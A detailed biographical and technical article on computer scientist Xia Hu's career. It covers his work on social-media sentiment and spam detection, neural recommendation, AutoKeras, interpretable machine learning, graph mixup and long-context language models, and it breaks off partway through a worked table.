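# Xia Hu: career and research from Arizona State University to Shanghai AI Laboratory

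## Education and doctoral research in data mining

Xia Hu (胡侠), who also goes by Ben Hu, is a computer scientist whose research ranges from data mining to the safety of large AI models. He is assistant director and leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *学术报告* (2026), Hefei University of Technology's announcement of a talk by Hu. He previously held faculty posts at Texas A&M University and Rice University. Because several researchers share his name, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Xia Ben Hu*, lists his affiliations to identify him: Beihang University, Arizona State, Texas A&M and Rice.

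Hu trained in data mining, the use of computation to find usable patterns in large collections of data. Much of that work depends on training a model on labelled examples. For instance, a researcher might collect a few thousand short messages and mark each one as positive or negative. A program turns each message into numbers, guesses its label with an adjustable formula (the model), measures how wrong the guesses are, and changes the numbers inside the formula, called weights, to reduce the error. Researchers then test the model on examples held back from training, because it can do well on the training examples just by memorising them.

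In the simplest models, the formula is a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the words in a message to get its score. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, so it can represent patterns that a single sum cannot. But it is hard to tell from millions of weights why the network gave a particular answer. This is one of the problems behind trustworthy AI, a field Hu took up later, which aims to make AI systems safe, reliable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. The doctoral paper discussed in this section uses a weighted sum.

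### Degrees and early posts

Hu earned a bachelor's degree in 2006 and a master's in 2009, both in computer science and engineering at Beihang University in Beijing, and a doctorate at Arizona State in 2015. The dates come from *Faculty*, Rice University's staff list for 2024–25, and the subject of the Beihang degrees comes from Hu's dissertation, *Mining Content and Relations for Social Spammer Detection* (2015). Huan Liu, who directed Arizona State's Data Mining and Machine Learning Lab, supervised the doctorate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Xia Ben Hu*, lists the same adviser, year and dissertation title.

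There is less evidence for Hu's other early posts. His Rice homepage lists, without dates, a period as a visiting student with Tat-Seng Chua at the National University of Singapore, a research internship at Microsoft Research, and postdoctoral work at Arizona State and the Phoenix Veterans Affairs Health Care System. A 2009 conference paper by Hu, Chua and two others, on grouping short texts using outside knowledge, supports the Singapore connection and suggests that he visited around the end of his master's degree. Chua and Hu wrote together again during Hu's Texas A&M years. Hu was therefore working on short texts before he reached Arizona, and he was still working on them four years after the paper.

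### Reading the mood of a tweet

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative feeling. Researchers had developed it largely on film and product reviews, which contain plenty of words for a program to count. Twitter posts, then capped at 140 characters, contain very few. Users also stretch words and coin new ones, so a spelling like "coooooool" may appear only once, and dictionaries of emotional words tend to miss it. A table of word counts for each post needs a new row for every odd spelling, and almost all its cells are empty.

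In *Exploiting Social Relations for Sentiment Analysis in Microblogging*, a paper for the February 2013 WSDM conference on web search and data mining, Hu, Tang and colleagues used information beyond the text of posts to analyze sentiment, drawing on two ideas from social science. Sentiment consistency is the claim that two posts by the same person are more likely to express the same sentiment than two posts picked at random. Emotional contagion is the same claim about posts by friends.

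Hu and colleagues first checked both claims on Twitter data by comparing the labels of linked pairs of posts with those of random pairs. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level for both kinds of link in both datasets. However, the test cannot distinguish contagion between friends from people's tendency to befriend those who resemble them, an alternative explanation that the researchers mention themselves. The classifier uses only the similarity between posts, so it does not depend on which explanation is correct.

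Nor was the general idea new. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *User-Level Sentiment Analysis Incorporating Social Networks*, had already shown that social ties improve estimates of what a user thinks. Hu and colleagues wanted a label for each single post, and they put the ties into the training procedure itself. Their method, SANT (short for "sociological approach to handling noisy and short texts"), picks the word weights $W$ that make this sum as small as possible:

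$$\tfrac12\lVert X^{\top}W-Y\rVert_F^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}XLX^{\top}W)+\beta\lVert W\rVert_1$$

$X$ records which words occur in which posts, and $Y$ holds the labels. The first term is ordinary least squares, which adds up the squared gaps between each post's score and its label. The last term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. It forces some weights to exactly zero, so that words related to the labels only by chance drop out of the model. Statisticians call these two terms together the lasso.

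The middle term brings in the social ties. Hu and colleagues built a table $A$ that links two posts if they share an author or if their authors are friends. $L$ is the Laplacian of that table, $D-A$, where $D$ has each post's number of links on its diagonal. For two-way links the trace works out as

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert\hat y_i-\hat y_j\rVert^2$$

with $\hat y_i$ the model's score for post $i$. Every linked pair therefore adds a cost equal to the squared difference between its two scores, and unlinked pairs add nothing. The setting $\alpha$ fixes how much this cost counts.

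A toy case with two posts shows the size of the effect. Two friends follow each other. One writes "brilliant", and an annotator labels it positive (+1). The other writes "sick", meaning it as praise, and the annotator labels it negative (−1). With one word per post, each score is just that word's weight; call the weights $a$ and $b$, and leave the $\beta$ term aside. The method then minimises

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(b+1)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(a-b)^2$$

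and the solution is $a=1/(1+2\alpha)$, $b=-a$. Without the social term the weights are +1 and −1. At $\alpha=0.05$, the value in the paper's main experiments, they are +0.91 and −0.91, so one friendship barely moves anything. Ties add up, though. If the "sick" post had links to $k$ positive posts whose scores stayed at +1, its weight would be $(k\alpha-1)/(k\alpha+1)$, which turns positive once $k$ passes 20. And at $\alpha=10$, the top of the range that Hu and colleagues tried, the two original weights shrink to about ±0.05 and the model can hardly tell the posts apart.

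The model uses the ties only during training. To label a new post, it adds up the learned weights of the post's words, without any information about the author's friends. Finding the weights also takes fairly little computation. The problem is convex, so any minimum the search reaches is the lowest possible value of the sum, and Hu and colleagues used an accelerated form of gradient descent whose remaining error falls roughly with the square of the number of steps.

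### What the tests found

Hu and colleagues tested SANT on parts of two public collections: 22,262 tweets by 8,467 users from the Stanford Twitter Sentiment set, and 1,827 tweets by 735 users from the Obama–McCain Debate set. The second set covers the presidential debate of 26 September 2008. At least three paid annotators labeled each of its tweets, and the majority vote decided the label. Hu and colleagues took the ties between users from a map of Twitter followers that another group had collected in July 2009. They trained on either 80% of the tweets or a tenth of that portion, tested on the remaining 20%, and reported the percentage of correct labels.

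| Method | Stanford, 10% of training data | Stanford, all | Debate, 10% of training data | Debate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 67.0 | 71.3 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| Lasso | 69.9 | 75.9 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| Minimum cuts (uses context within the text) | 67.7 | 75.7 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| Ratio of emotional words | 69.9 | 76.3 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| SANT | 76.4 | 79.6 | 68.5 | 76.3 |

SANT scores highest in every column. With all the training data, Hu and colleagues report relative gains of 11.5% and 15.7% over least squares, but least squares is a weak baseline. SANT leads the best competitor by 3.3 percentage points on the Stanford tweets and 5.4 on the debate tweets. Because SANT without its social term is essentially the lasso, comparing the two isolates the effect of social ties. Going from least squares to the lasso adds 4.6 points on the Stanford data and 4.9 on the debate data, and including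 the ties adds another 3.7 and 5.4. The ties therefore help about as much as the older technique of discarding useless words.

The results with little training data are arguably more interesting, since labels cost money. On the Stanford tweets, SANT trained on a tenth of the labels matches the best competing method trained on all of them. On the debate tweets, it scores 68.5% with a tenth of the labels, below the lasso's 70.9% with all of them.

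Hu and colleagues also tried giving the ties to an ordinary classifier as extra features. Classifiers that used ties without words did only slightly better than chance. Classifiers that used both did better, but still worse than SANT, so the gain depends on how a method uses the network. When the researchers tested the two kinds of link separately, the results were comparable. They had expected shared authorship to matter more, and suggest that it didn't because it produces far fewer links. That seems plausible, given an average of about two and a half tweets per user.

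These results may not generalize widely. Hu and colleagues dropped every user who had no friends in the follower map or fewer than two tweets, so the main tests cover only people whose connections and posts the method can use. The map also dates from about ten months after the debate. Both main tests leave out neutral posts, which are common in practice. In a preliminary run on 3,269 debate tweets with a third, neutral class, SANT's accuracy fell to 58.3%. It still beat least squares by a relative 11.7%, but it misclassified about two in five posts, which falls short of what the advertising and disaster relief uses mentioned at the start of the paper would need.

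SANT needs labels. In a companion paper from the same year, *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis with Emotional Signals*, Hu, Tang and colleagues tried to do without labels by using cues that users supply unprompted, such as emoticons.

### Spammers, who make friends on purpose

The dissertation uses the same kinds of data, short texts and network ties, for the harder problem of detecting social spammers, which are fake accounts that flood other users with unwanted content. The ties are unreliable here because many Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, out of courtesy. A spammer can therefore quickly collect a respectable set of followers, and a method that treats connections as a sign of trust will fail to detect the spammer.

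*Social Spammer Detection in Microblogging* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2013) models the content of posts and the network together in one optimisation problem. Because spammers change their tactics, a fixed model becomes outdated, and *Online Social Spammer Detection* (Hu, Tang and Liu, 2014) shows how to update the model efficiently as new data arrive. Hu's dissertation adds sentiment as a further clue. It also addresses the shortage of labels by choosing which posts are most worth labelling and by using existing knowledge about spam from other media, where public labelled data exist.

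### Honours up to 2015

Hu's biographies list several prizes from these years, but the original sources describe some of them differently. The President's Award for Innovation, which he lists for 2014, was a team prize. Arizona State University's *University innovators lauded for disaster relief, virtual learning tools* names eighteen people for the winning project from Liu's lab, including Hu. The university gave the award for TweetTracker, TweetXplorer and ASU Coordination Tracker, programs that help emergency workers find useful information in large volumes of social media posts.

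It is unclear how much of that software Hu built. Arizona State University's *Spring 2015 Outstanding ASU Graduate Engineering Students* (2015) credits him with building all three systems. The university's earlier article, *Making social media an effective tool for humanitarian aid, national defense* (2013), names three other doctoral students, Shamanth Kumar, Fred Morstatter and Huiji Gao, as leaders of the teams refining the lab's three systems. Because the 2013 account was written during the work and is more specific about who did what, it is safer to describe Hu as a member of the team.

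The 2015 profile marks an honour that Hu received individually, as one of nine graduate students chosen that spring. Each of the six engineering schools could name up to two outstanding graduate students for academic performance and a wider contribution such as research or leadership. In the profile, Liu praised Hu's "world-leading" knowledge of data mining, though this was an adviser's tribute to a departing student.

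The Atluri Award, which Hu received in 2015, was a student scholarship from the Phoenix section of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, according to an older version of Hu's own biography in Coursalytics' *Xia Hu*. The IEEE Phoenix Section (2020) also lists it among its student scholarships, with two recipients and only graduate students eligible. The Hefei notice of 2026 calls it the "IEEE Atluri scholar award" and puts it next to a career prize from a major data-mining conference, which makes it sound more prestigious.

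Hu also lists being shortlisted for best paper at WSDM 2013 but doesn't name the paper. It may well have been the sentiment paper, but he also co-authored a second paper at the conference, on predicting which users trust each other.

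## Texas A&M University: recommendation, automated machine learning and explanation

Hu joined the computer science faculty at Texas A&M between 2015, when he finished his doctorate, and April 2017, when a conference paper listed the university as his affiliation. He was still an assistant professor in April 2019, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Machine learning meets finance* (2019). By October 2020 he was listing himself as an associate professor in *AutoML Systems in Action*, a set of slides for a talk, so he was promoted in the eighteen months between. His homepage doesn't date his appointment, his promotion or the founding of his research group, the DATA Lab (Data Analytics at Texas A&M).

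Many of the honours Hu lists come from these years. The best known is his 2018 CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for faculty early in their careers. Texas A&M's engineering bodies gave him an Engineering Genesis Award in 2017, a young faculty fellowship in 2018 and a dean's excellence award in 2019. Adobe and J.P. Morgan also gave him research awards in 2019. He also lists best-paper nominations at the WWW and ICDM conferences that year, but doesn't name the papers. In 2021 he received the Rising Star Award from SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

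### Recommendation with a learned network

The April 2017 paper, *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017), is largely a Singapore work. Its first author was Xiangnan He of the National University of Singapore, and its last was Tat-Seng Chua, Hu's former host there. Hu was fifth of six. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* addresses how to recommend films or pictures to people from records of what many users have already chosen. The records contain only ones and zeros. A one means that the user watched the film, and a zero may mean that the user disliked it or never came across it.

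The standard method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns from the records. It scores a pair with the inner product of the two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_{ui}=\mathbf p_u\cdot\mathbf q_i=\sum_k p_{uk}\,q_{ik}$$

If a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a film at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the first film ranks higher.

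He and colleagues argued that this formula is too rigid and illustrated the point with four users and two-number embeddings. Users 2 and 3 have the most similar histories (0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by users 1 and 2 (0.5) and users 1 and 3 (0.4), so user 2 has to lie between the other two. User 4 is most similar to user 1 (0.6), then user 3 (0.4), then user 2 (0.2). But every position close to user 1 is nearer to user 2 than to user 3, so the model wrongly ranks user 2 as more similar to user 4 than user 3 is. The researchers conceded that longer embeddings would solve this, at the risk of fitting noise.

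Their alternative joins the two embeddings end to end and passes them through a neural network, which learns its own scoring rule:

$$\hat y_{ui}=\sigma\big(\mathbf h^{\top}\phi_L(\dots\phi_2([\mathbf p_u;\mathbf q_i])\dots)\big)$$

Each $\phi$ is a layer that takes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero, $\mathbf h$ holds the final weights, and $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The full model, NeuMF, runs this network beside a weighted inner product, with separate embeddings for each, and combines the two outputs. For training, He and colleagues treated the task as yes-or-no classification and paired every recorded choice with four items drawn at random from those the user had not chosen.

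They tested the models on about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users, which they reduced to rated or not rated, and on 1.5 million pins by 55,187 users of the image site Pinterest. They hid each user's latest item and asked the model to rank it against 100 random items that the user had not chosen. The hit ratio is the share of users whose hidden item reached the top ten, and a second measure, NDCG, gives more credit for a higher place. On average, NeuMF beat eALS and BPR, two established ways of training matrix factorization, by 4.5% and 4.9% in relative terms. Adding layers also helped the network alone, whose hit ratio on MovieLens, with the smallest setting, rose from 0.628 with one hidden layer to 0.678 with four. But the network alone, with three layers, did slightly worse than the weighted inner product alone.

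Three years later, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues at Google Research re-examined that comparison in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020). They used the same data splits and evaluation code, but trained an ordinary inner-product model with more carefully chosen settings. That model beat the learned network on both datasets and both measures at every embedding size. It also beat NeuMF in every case except one hit ratio on MovieLens, where the two practically tied.

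| Method | MovieLens hit ratio | MovieLens NDCG | Pinterest hit ratio | Pinterest NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.454 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.141 |
| SLIM, a linear method from 2011 | 0.716 | 0.447 | 0.868 | 0.560 |
| NeuMF, as first published (largest size) | 0.730 | 0.447 | 0.877 | 0.552 |
| NeuMF, as others re-ran it | 0.709 | 0.435 | 0.878 | 0.558 |
| Inner product, as tuned by Rendle and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.452 | 0.890 | 0.579 |

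The re-run figures come from a 2019 study by Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and others, who found that the original experiment had used the test data to pick its best training round, which inflates a method's results. Rendle and colleagues chose all their settings on separate validation data and still got better results.

A network that can approximate any continuous function can still lose to one fixed formula because its layers only add and clip. They never multiply one input by another, so the network has to learn to approximate multiplication from examples. Rendle and colleagues measured how hard this is by training networks on artificial data whose true scores were inner products plus noise. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the extra error was still above 0.02. They had matched the error scale to the Netflix Prize, a film-rating contest in which entrants needed about a year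 to reduce their error by 0.01.

They also explain why the weighted inner product in the 2017 paper did worse than their plain inner product. Training normally includes a penalty on large embeddings, which discourages the model from fitting noise. If the model can shrink the embeddings and enlarge the extra weights to compensate, its scores stay the same and the penalty has no effect. The extra weights add no expressive power, because the embeddings could absorb them.

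Another objection is that the network needs more computation. It takes about $d^2$ steps to score one item, compared with about $d$ for an inner product of vectors of length $d$. More importantly, fast search methods can find the items with the highest inner products among millions in a few milliseconds, and Rendle and colleagues knew of no equivalent for learned scoring rules.

The paper's central claim therefore fails on its own two datasets, although Rendle and colleagues allow that better-tuned networks or other data might give a different result. They don't object to all uses of neural networks in recommendation, since a deep network can produce the embeddings that an inner product then compares. Their winning model also uses the 2017 paper's yes-or-no training with randomly drawn negatives. Despite this criticism, *A Survey on Deep Neural Networks in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation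 Systems* (2024) presents neural collaborative filtering as the advance from inner products to modern methods.

### AutoKeras

He and colleagues chose the shape of their network by a rule of thumb, making each layer half as wide as the one below. Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make such choices, and neural architecture search is the part of it that looks for a good layout of layers. Early systems needed a great deal of computing time. The time a search takes is the number of networks it tries multiplied by the average time to train one, and many systems trained a large number of networks from scratch.

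Jin, Song and Hu (2018) tried to reduce both factors in *Auto-Keras*, a paper that appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in 2019. Haifeng Jin and Qingquan Song were Hu's doctoral students. Jin is the software's creator and project lead, according to GitNation's speaker profile, *Haifeng Jin*.

Network morphism reduces the training time. The program takes a network it has already trained and inserts a layer, widens one, or adds a skip connection, which carries one layer's output past the layers after it. It sets the new weights so that the larger network at first gives the same outputs as the old one. Training then needs only a few more passes through the data. A widened layer passes on more numbers than the next layer was built to accept, so the program finds and adjusts every other layer the change affects.

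Bayesian optimization reduces the number of networks. It uses the results so far to guess how well an untried network would do, and how uncertain that guess is. AutoKeras makes the guess with a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar inputs give similar results. Such a model usually compares lists of numbers of equal length, and network layouts do not come in that form. Jin and colleagues therefore defined similarity by the edits needed to turn one network into another:

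$$d(f_a,f_b)=D_l+\lambda D_s,\qquad \kappa(f_a,f_b)=e^{-\rho^2(d(f_a,f_b))}$$

$D_l$ counts edits to layers, $D_s$ counts edits to skip connections, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Inserting a layer costs 1. Widening a layer costs the difference between the two widths divided by the larger one. For example, turning a network with layers of width 64 and 64 into one with widths 64, 128 and 128 takes one inserted layer (1) and one widening from 64 to 128 (0.5), so the distance is 1.5. The function $\rho$ adjusts distances so that the Gaussian process stays mathematically valid. Without that adjustment, the similarity $\kappa$ here would be about 0.11, compared with 1 for identical networks. Finding the exact edit distance between two graphs is computationally intractable in general, so AutoKeras uses an approximation.

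The program then has to pick the next network to train. It looks for the lowest value of

$$\alpha(f)=\mu(f)-\beta\,\sigma(f)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted error, $\sigma$ the uncertainty and $\beta$ a setting that Jin and colleagues fixed at 2.5. Suppose one candidate has a predicted error of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another 13% with an uncertainty of 2. Their values are 9.5 and 8, so the program tries the second, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better.

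The candidate networks form a tree, with each network branching into those that a single edit can produce. The program keeps a queue with the most promising network at the front, samples eight edits of that network, and estimates $\alpha$ for each result. It sometimes adds a network that looks unpromising to the queue, but does so less often as the search goes on. Because edits can only enlarge a network, the program puts every trained network back in the queue at the start of each round so that the search can return to small early designs. After training the chosen network, the program updates its predictions and starts the next round.

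Jin and colleagues ran each method for 12 hours on a single graphics card, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The figures are the percentage of test images that the final network misclassified.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.79 | 16.86 | 11.36 |
| SEAS, an earlier morphism method | 1.07 | 12.43 | 8.05 |
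| NASBOT, an earlier Bayesian method | – | 12.30 | – |
| AutoKeras without Bayesian optimization | 1.56 | 13.84 | 9.13 |
| AutoKeras without morphism | 1.83 | 12.90 | 7.99 |
| AutoKeras search | 0.55 | 11.44 | 7.42 |
| AutoKeras as released | 0.60 | 3.60 | 6.72 |

The two reduced versions show that both ideas contribute. Morphism helps only by making the search faster. After the same number of networks, the search reaches about the same error with or without morphism, but with it the program evaluates far more networks in 12 hours. The evidence for the similarity measure is weaker. Jin and colleagues compared it with how close the networks' actual error rates were, and report a mean squared difference of 0.112 on a scale from −1 to 1. They give no figure for a rival measure, so it is hard to tell whether that is good.

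The released program, shown in the last row, starts from ResNet and DenseNet, two strong designs by human researchers, and uses better training schedules. Jin and colleagues state that its results are not directly comparable with the others. The drop in error from 11.44% to 3.60% on CIFAR10 therefore can't be credited to the search. Measuring what the search adds would require the error of ResNet and DenseNet with the same training and no search, which the comparison doesn't include.

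AutoKeras was free, ran on the user's own computer and needed as few as three lines of code, at a time when the main alternatives were paid cloud services. Others soon built on it. *Auptimizer* (2019), which describes an open-source tuning framework, uses AutoKeras to find a layout and then tunes the remaining settings with its own framework.

Hu claims on his homepage that AutoKeras became the "most used" automated deep learning system on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and Manning, a publisher of technical books, repeats the claim in his author profile. Both pages cite over 8,000 stars and 1,000 forks. Stars are bookmarks and forks are copies of the code, so neither measures the number of users, and neither page gives figures for a competitor. The numbers are also undated, so they don't show how many people use AutoKeras now or how actively it is maintained.

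Its developers have moved to industry. While still a doctoral candidate, Jin joined Google's team for Keras, the neural-network library on which AutoKeras is built. Song finished his doctorate under Hu in 2021, worked at LinkedIn and is now at OpenAI. Jin, Song and Hu wrote a textbook for Manning, *Automated Machine Learning in Action*.

By 2020 the lab was extending the approach to other tasks. In the slides from that October, Hu described a system that builds recommendation models from interchangeable blocks, with neural collaborative filtering as one example, and balances accuracy against the amount of computation required. Another system detects outliers, the rare records that don't fit the rest. It has to choose a definition of "outlier" as well as a network, because the points far from every cluster may not be the ones that a model reconstructs badly. Ordinary architecture search doesn't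 make that choice, and it also works poorly on data in which almost every example is normal.

According to Hu's profiles, Apple has included the group's anomaly-detection work in a production system. He doesn't name the method or the product, and he is the only source for the claim, though he also lists Apple among his sponsors.

### Explaining what a model has done

Networks designed by a program are even harder to understand than those designed by people, and in the same slides Hu named explainability as a next step for AutoML. His group had already worked for some years on interpretability, the study of why a model produced a given output. The US defence research agency DARPA supported the lab through its explainable AI programme, among others. J.P. Morgan's 2019 award paid for a project with four of Hu's doctoral students. According to Georgia Tech's *Xu Chu Named Inaugural JP Morgan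 AI Research Award Recipient*, there were 47 winners. The bank had a practical interest in the work, because an analyst needs to know why a model has flagged a payment as fraud. Hu described the general problem to Texas A&M Engineering in similar terms, adding that a model is hard to improve when people cannot see why it fails.

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) surveys the field and divides its methods into two kinds. An intrinsically interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, like the sentiment model from Hu's doctorate. A post-hoc method explains a complicated model without changing it. The paper describes the choice as a trade-off. An intrinsically interpretable model provides an accurate explanation but may predict less accurately, while a post-hoc method keeps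 the original model's full accuracy but explains it only approximately.

One common post-hoc method explains a single prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording the complicated model's output for each, and fitting a small weighted sum to those outputs. The weights then show which features mattered near that input. Another method covers up part of the input and measures how much the prediction changes. Du and colleagues point out that the covering can mislead, since the model may treat a green patch over part of a photograph as evidence of grass. Their group's method, guided feature inversion, uses the network's internal layers to find the region of an image that drove the prediction.

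Readable models are useful for more than building trust. In one case from the survey, a rule-based model for pneumonia patients contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who were protected by that treatment. People could see this danger only because they could read the rule.

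A post-hoc explanation may not describe the model at all. Du and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation can make sense to a person while the model works in an entirely different way, and that when an explanation looks strange, it is extremely hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. They called designing a good measure of an explanation's faithfulness to the model an open problem. Their advice that explanations should fit what users already believe is in some tension with this concern. An applicant refused a mortgage will find "poor credit history" a more credible reason than "unmarried", but if the model did rely on marital status, the more credible explanation hides the fault.

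The doubt remains in later reviews. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that critics often accuse post-hoc methods of giving false explanations, and that some question whether it is reasonable to expect to explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022) finds such methods workable for auditing but unreliable in certain scenarios, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) reports that many researchers prefer models that are interpretable from the start. These are reviewers' judgements, not measurements of how often explanations are wrong.

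Post-hoc methods are useful mainly because they work on models already in use. The 2021 survey gives the example of legal proceedings, where someone may have to account for a decision after it was made. J.P. Morgan lists its project as "Post-hoc Prediction Interpretation of Deep Learning in Finance Applications". For a bank with a working fraud model, such an explanation is probably best treated as a lead to check. If the explanation is that a payment was flagged because of the time of day, an analyst can change the time, run the model again and see whether the flag disappears.

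## Rice University: graph data and cheaper language models

Hu moved to Rice University in Houston in 2021, the year listed beside his name in the university's *2024-2025 General Announcements* (2024). His research group moved with him and now appears on GitHub as the Data Analytics Lab at Rice University. Some of his co-authors stayed at Texas A&M and still gave it as their affiliation in 2024.

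Hu was promoted to full professor at Rice after 2021, but the biographies on Coursalytics and his homepage don't give the year. The Coursalytics biography, which is older, describes him as an associate professor at Rice, the rank he had already reached at Texas A&M. His homepage gives his title as professor and mentions a conference programme he chaired in 2024, so that version probably dates from 2024 or later. The Rice staff list of April 2024 has him as an assistant professor, which is probably a clerical error because it would have been a demotion.

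According to Hefei University of Technology's *Efficient LLM Serving via Lossy Computation* (2026), the notice for a talk Hu gave in January 2026, he directed a data science centre at Rice. Rice's own pages don't support this. The staff list names Christopher Jermaine as "Director of Data Science" and gives Hu no directorship. The closest match by name is the Center for Transforming Data to Knowledge, which opened in 2018 with Genevera Allen as founding director, according to Rice University (2018). Hu may have taken a post there or elsewhere after April 2024, or the phrase may be a loose translation of his own lab's name.

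According to the Hefei notice, Hu also co-founded a company, AIPOW, as its chief scientist. The notice gives no founding date or product, and Hu doesn't mention the company on his homepage.

His honours from these years are better documented, though mostly by Hu himself. Besides the SIGKDD award, he received a second J.P. Morgan faculty award in 2021 and a prize for teaching and research from Rice's engineering school in 2023. He also lists a best demonstration paper at the CIKM conference in 2022 and a best student paper at AMIA, the medical informatics meeting, in 2023. The most prominent is an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, for a method called G-Mixup.

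### Averaging two kinds of graph

A graph here is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the users in an online discussion. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then combines the numbers from all the nodes to predict a label for the whole graph. Training it requires labelled examples, and researchers often create extra ones artificially.

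For images, a technique called mixup does this by blending two pictures pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. Graphs can't be blended this way directly because they can differ in their number of nodes, and their nodes have no set correspondence.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *G-Mixup*, blended the probabilities that generate the graphs instead. A graphon is a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ in which $x$ and $y$ are positions between 0 and 1, and the value is the probability of an edge between nodes at those positions. Han and colleagues assume that all graphs of one class come from the same graphon. To estimate it, they line up the nodes of each graph by a measure such as the number of edges per node, then combine the aligned graphs into a $K\times K$ grid of probabilities, where $K$ is the average number of nodes. For two classes $A$ and $B$, they then compute

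$$W_{\text{new}}=\lambda W_A+(1-\lambda)W_B,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

with $y$ the label and $\lambda$ the share of class $A$. To produce a training graph, the program draws $K$ positions at random and decides each possible edge with a weighted coin toss.

Suppose that graphs in class A have two groups of nodes, with an edge probability of 0.8 inside a group and 0.1 between groups. In class B the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.75$, the mixed graphon has probabilities of 0.65 and 0.225. A ten-node graph sampled from it, with five nodes in each group, has the label 75% A and 25% B. On average it has 13 edges inside the groups and 5.6 between them, compared with 16 and 2.5 for class A and 4 and 15 for class B.

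Han and colleagues also proved that small patterns of edges survive the mixing to some extent. For a pattern $F$ with $e(F)$ edges,

$$|t(F,W_{\text{new}})-t(F,W_A)|\le(1-\lambda)\,e(F)\,\lVert W_B-W_A\rVert_\square$$

where $t$ measures how common the pattern is and the last factor, the cut norm, measures how far apart the two graphons are. In the example the cut norm is 0.15, so the frequency of triangles can change by at most 0.11. It actually falls from 0.134 to 0.093. The bound is correct but loose, since it would also permit a loss of most of the triangles.

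The experiments used networks from the film database IMDb and the discussion site Reddit. G-Mixup gave the best accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons and beat training without extra graphs by 2.84% overall, but the gains varied widely. On a two-class Reddit dataset, it raised the accuracy of one standard network from 78.8% to 89.8%. Graphs in one class have a single node with very many edges and graphs in the other have two such nodes, a difference that a graphon captures well. On an eleven-class Reddit dataset, the same network improved from 46.9% to 48.1%, and another from 50.2% to 50.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

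G-Mixup also helped when the researchers corrupted the graphs. With 30% false edges, accuracy was 77.0% with G-Mixup and 72.3% without it. With 30% of edges missing, accuracy was 67.5% with it and 65.0% without it, but both results varied by almost nine points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence of a benefit.

Later work relaxed two of the method's assumptions. G-Mixup generates all its new graphs at one fixed size. *Scalable Implicit Graphon Learning* (2024) replaces the grid with a continuous function that can generate graphs of any size. *From Moments to Models* (2025) allows several graphons per class instead of one, and its mixup method consistently outperformed a single-graphon version on seven public datasets. Several graphons make sense for a class such as "toxic molecules", whose members may have little structure in common.

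### Reading past the training length

At ICML 2024, Hu's group presented two methods for large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Both methods make it easier to use an existing model on long texts without retraining it.

Such a model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. In a step called attention, it compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that each comparison reflects the distance between the two tokens.

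Meta's Llama-2 was trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, so its training included no larger distances between tokens. Its predictions become much worse on longer texts. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, is 9.2 on books cut to 4,096 tokens and over 1,000 at 6,144.

Jin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, attributed the failure to the unfamiliar distances and not to an inability to follow long texts. (The first author is Hongye Jin, not the Haifeng Jin of AutoKeras.) They reasoned that a reader needs the exact order of nearby words but only the rough location of distant ones. Their method, SelfExtend, keeps exact distances within a window of $w$ tokens. Beyond it, the method divides each position by a group size $G$ and rounds down, so that neighbouring tokens share a number. A query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ then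 have the distance

$$\lfloor m/G\rfloor-\lfloor n/G\rfloor+w-\lfloor w/G\rfloor$$

The last two terms shift the grouped distances so that they continue where the exact ones stop. Take a model that trained on 7 tokens and therefore knows distances 0 to 6. With $w=4$ and $G=2$, it can read 10 tokens. From the last of them, at position 9, the distances are:

| Position of token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
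|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
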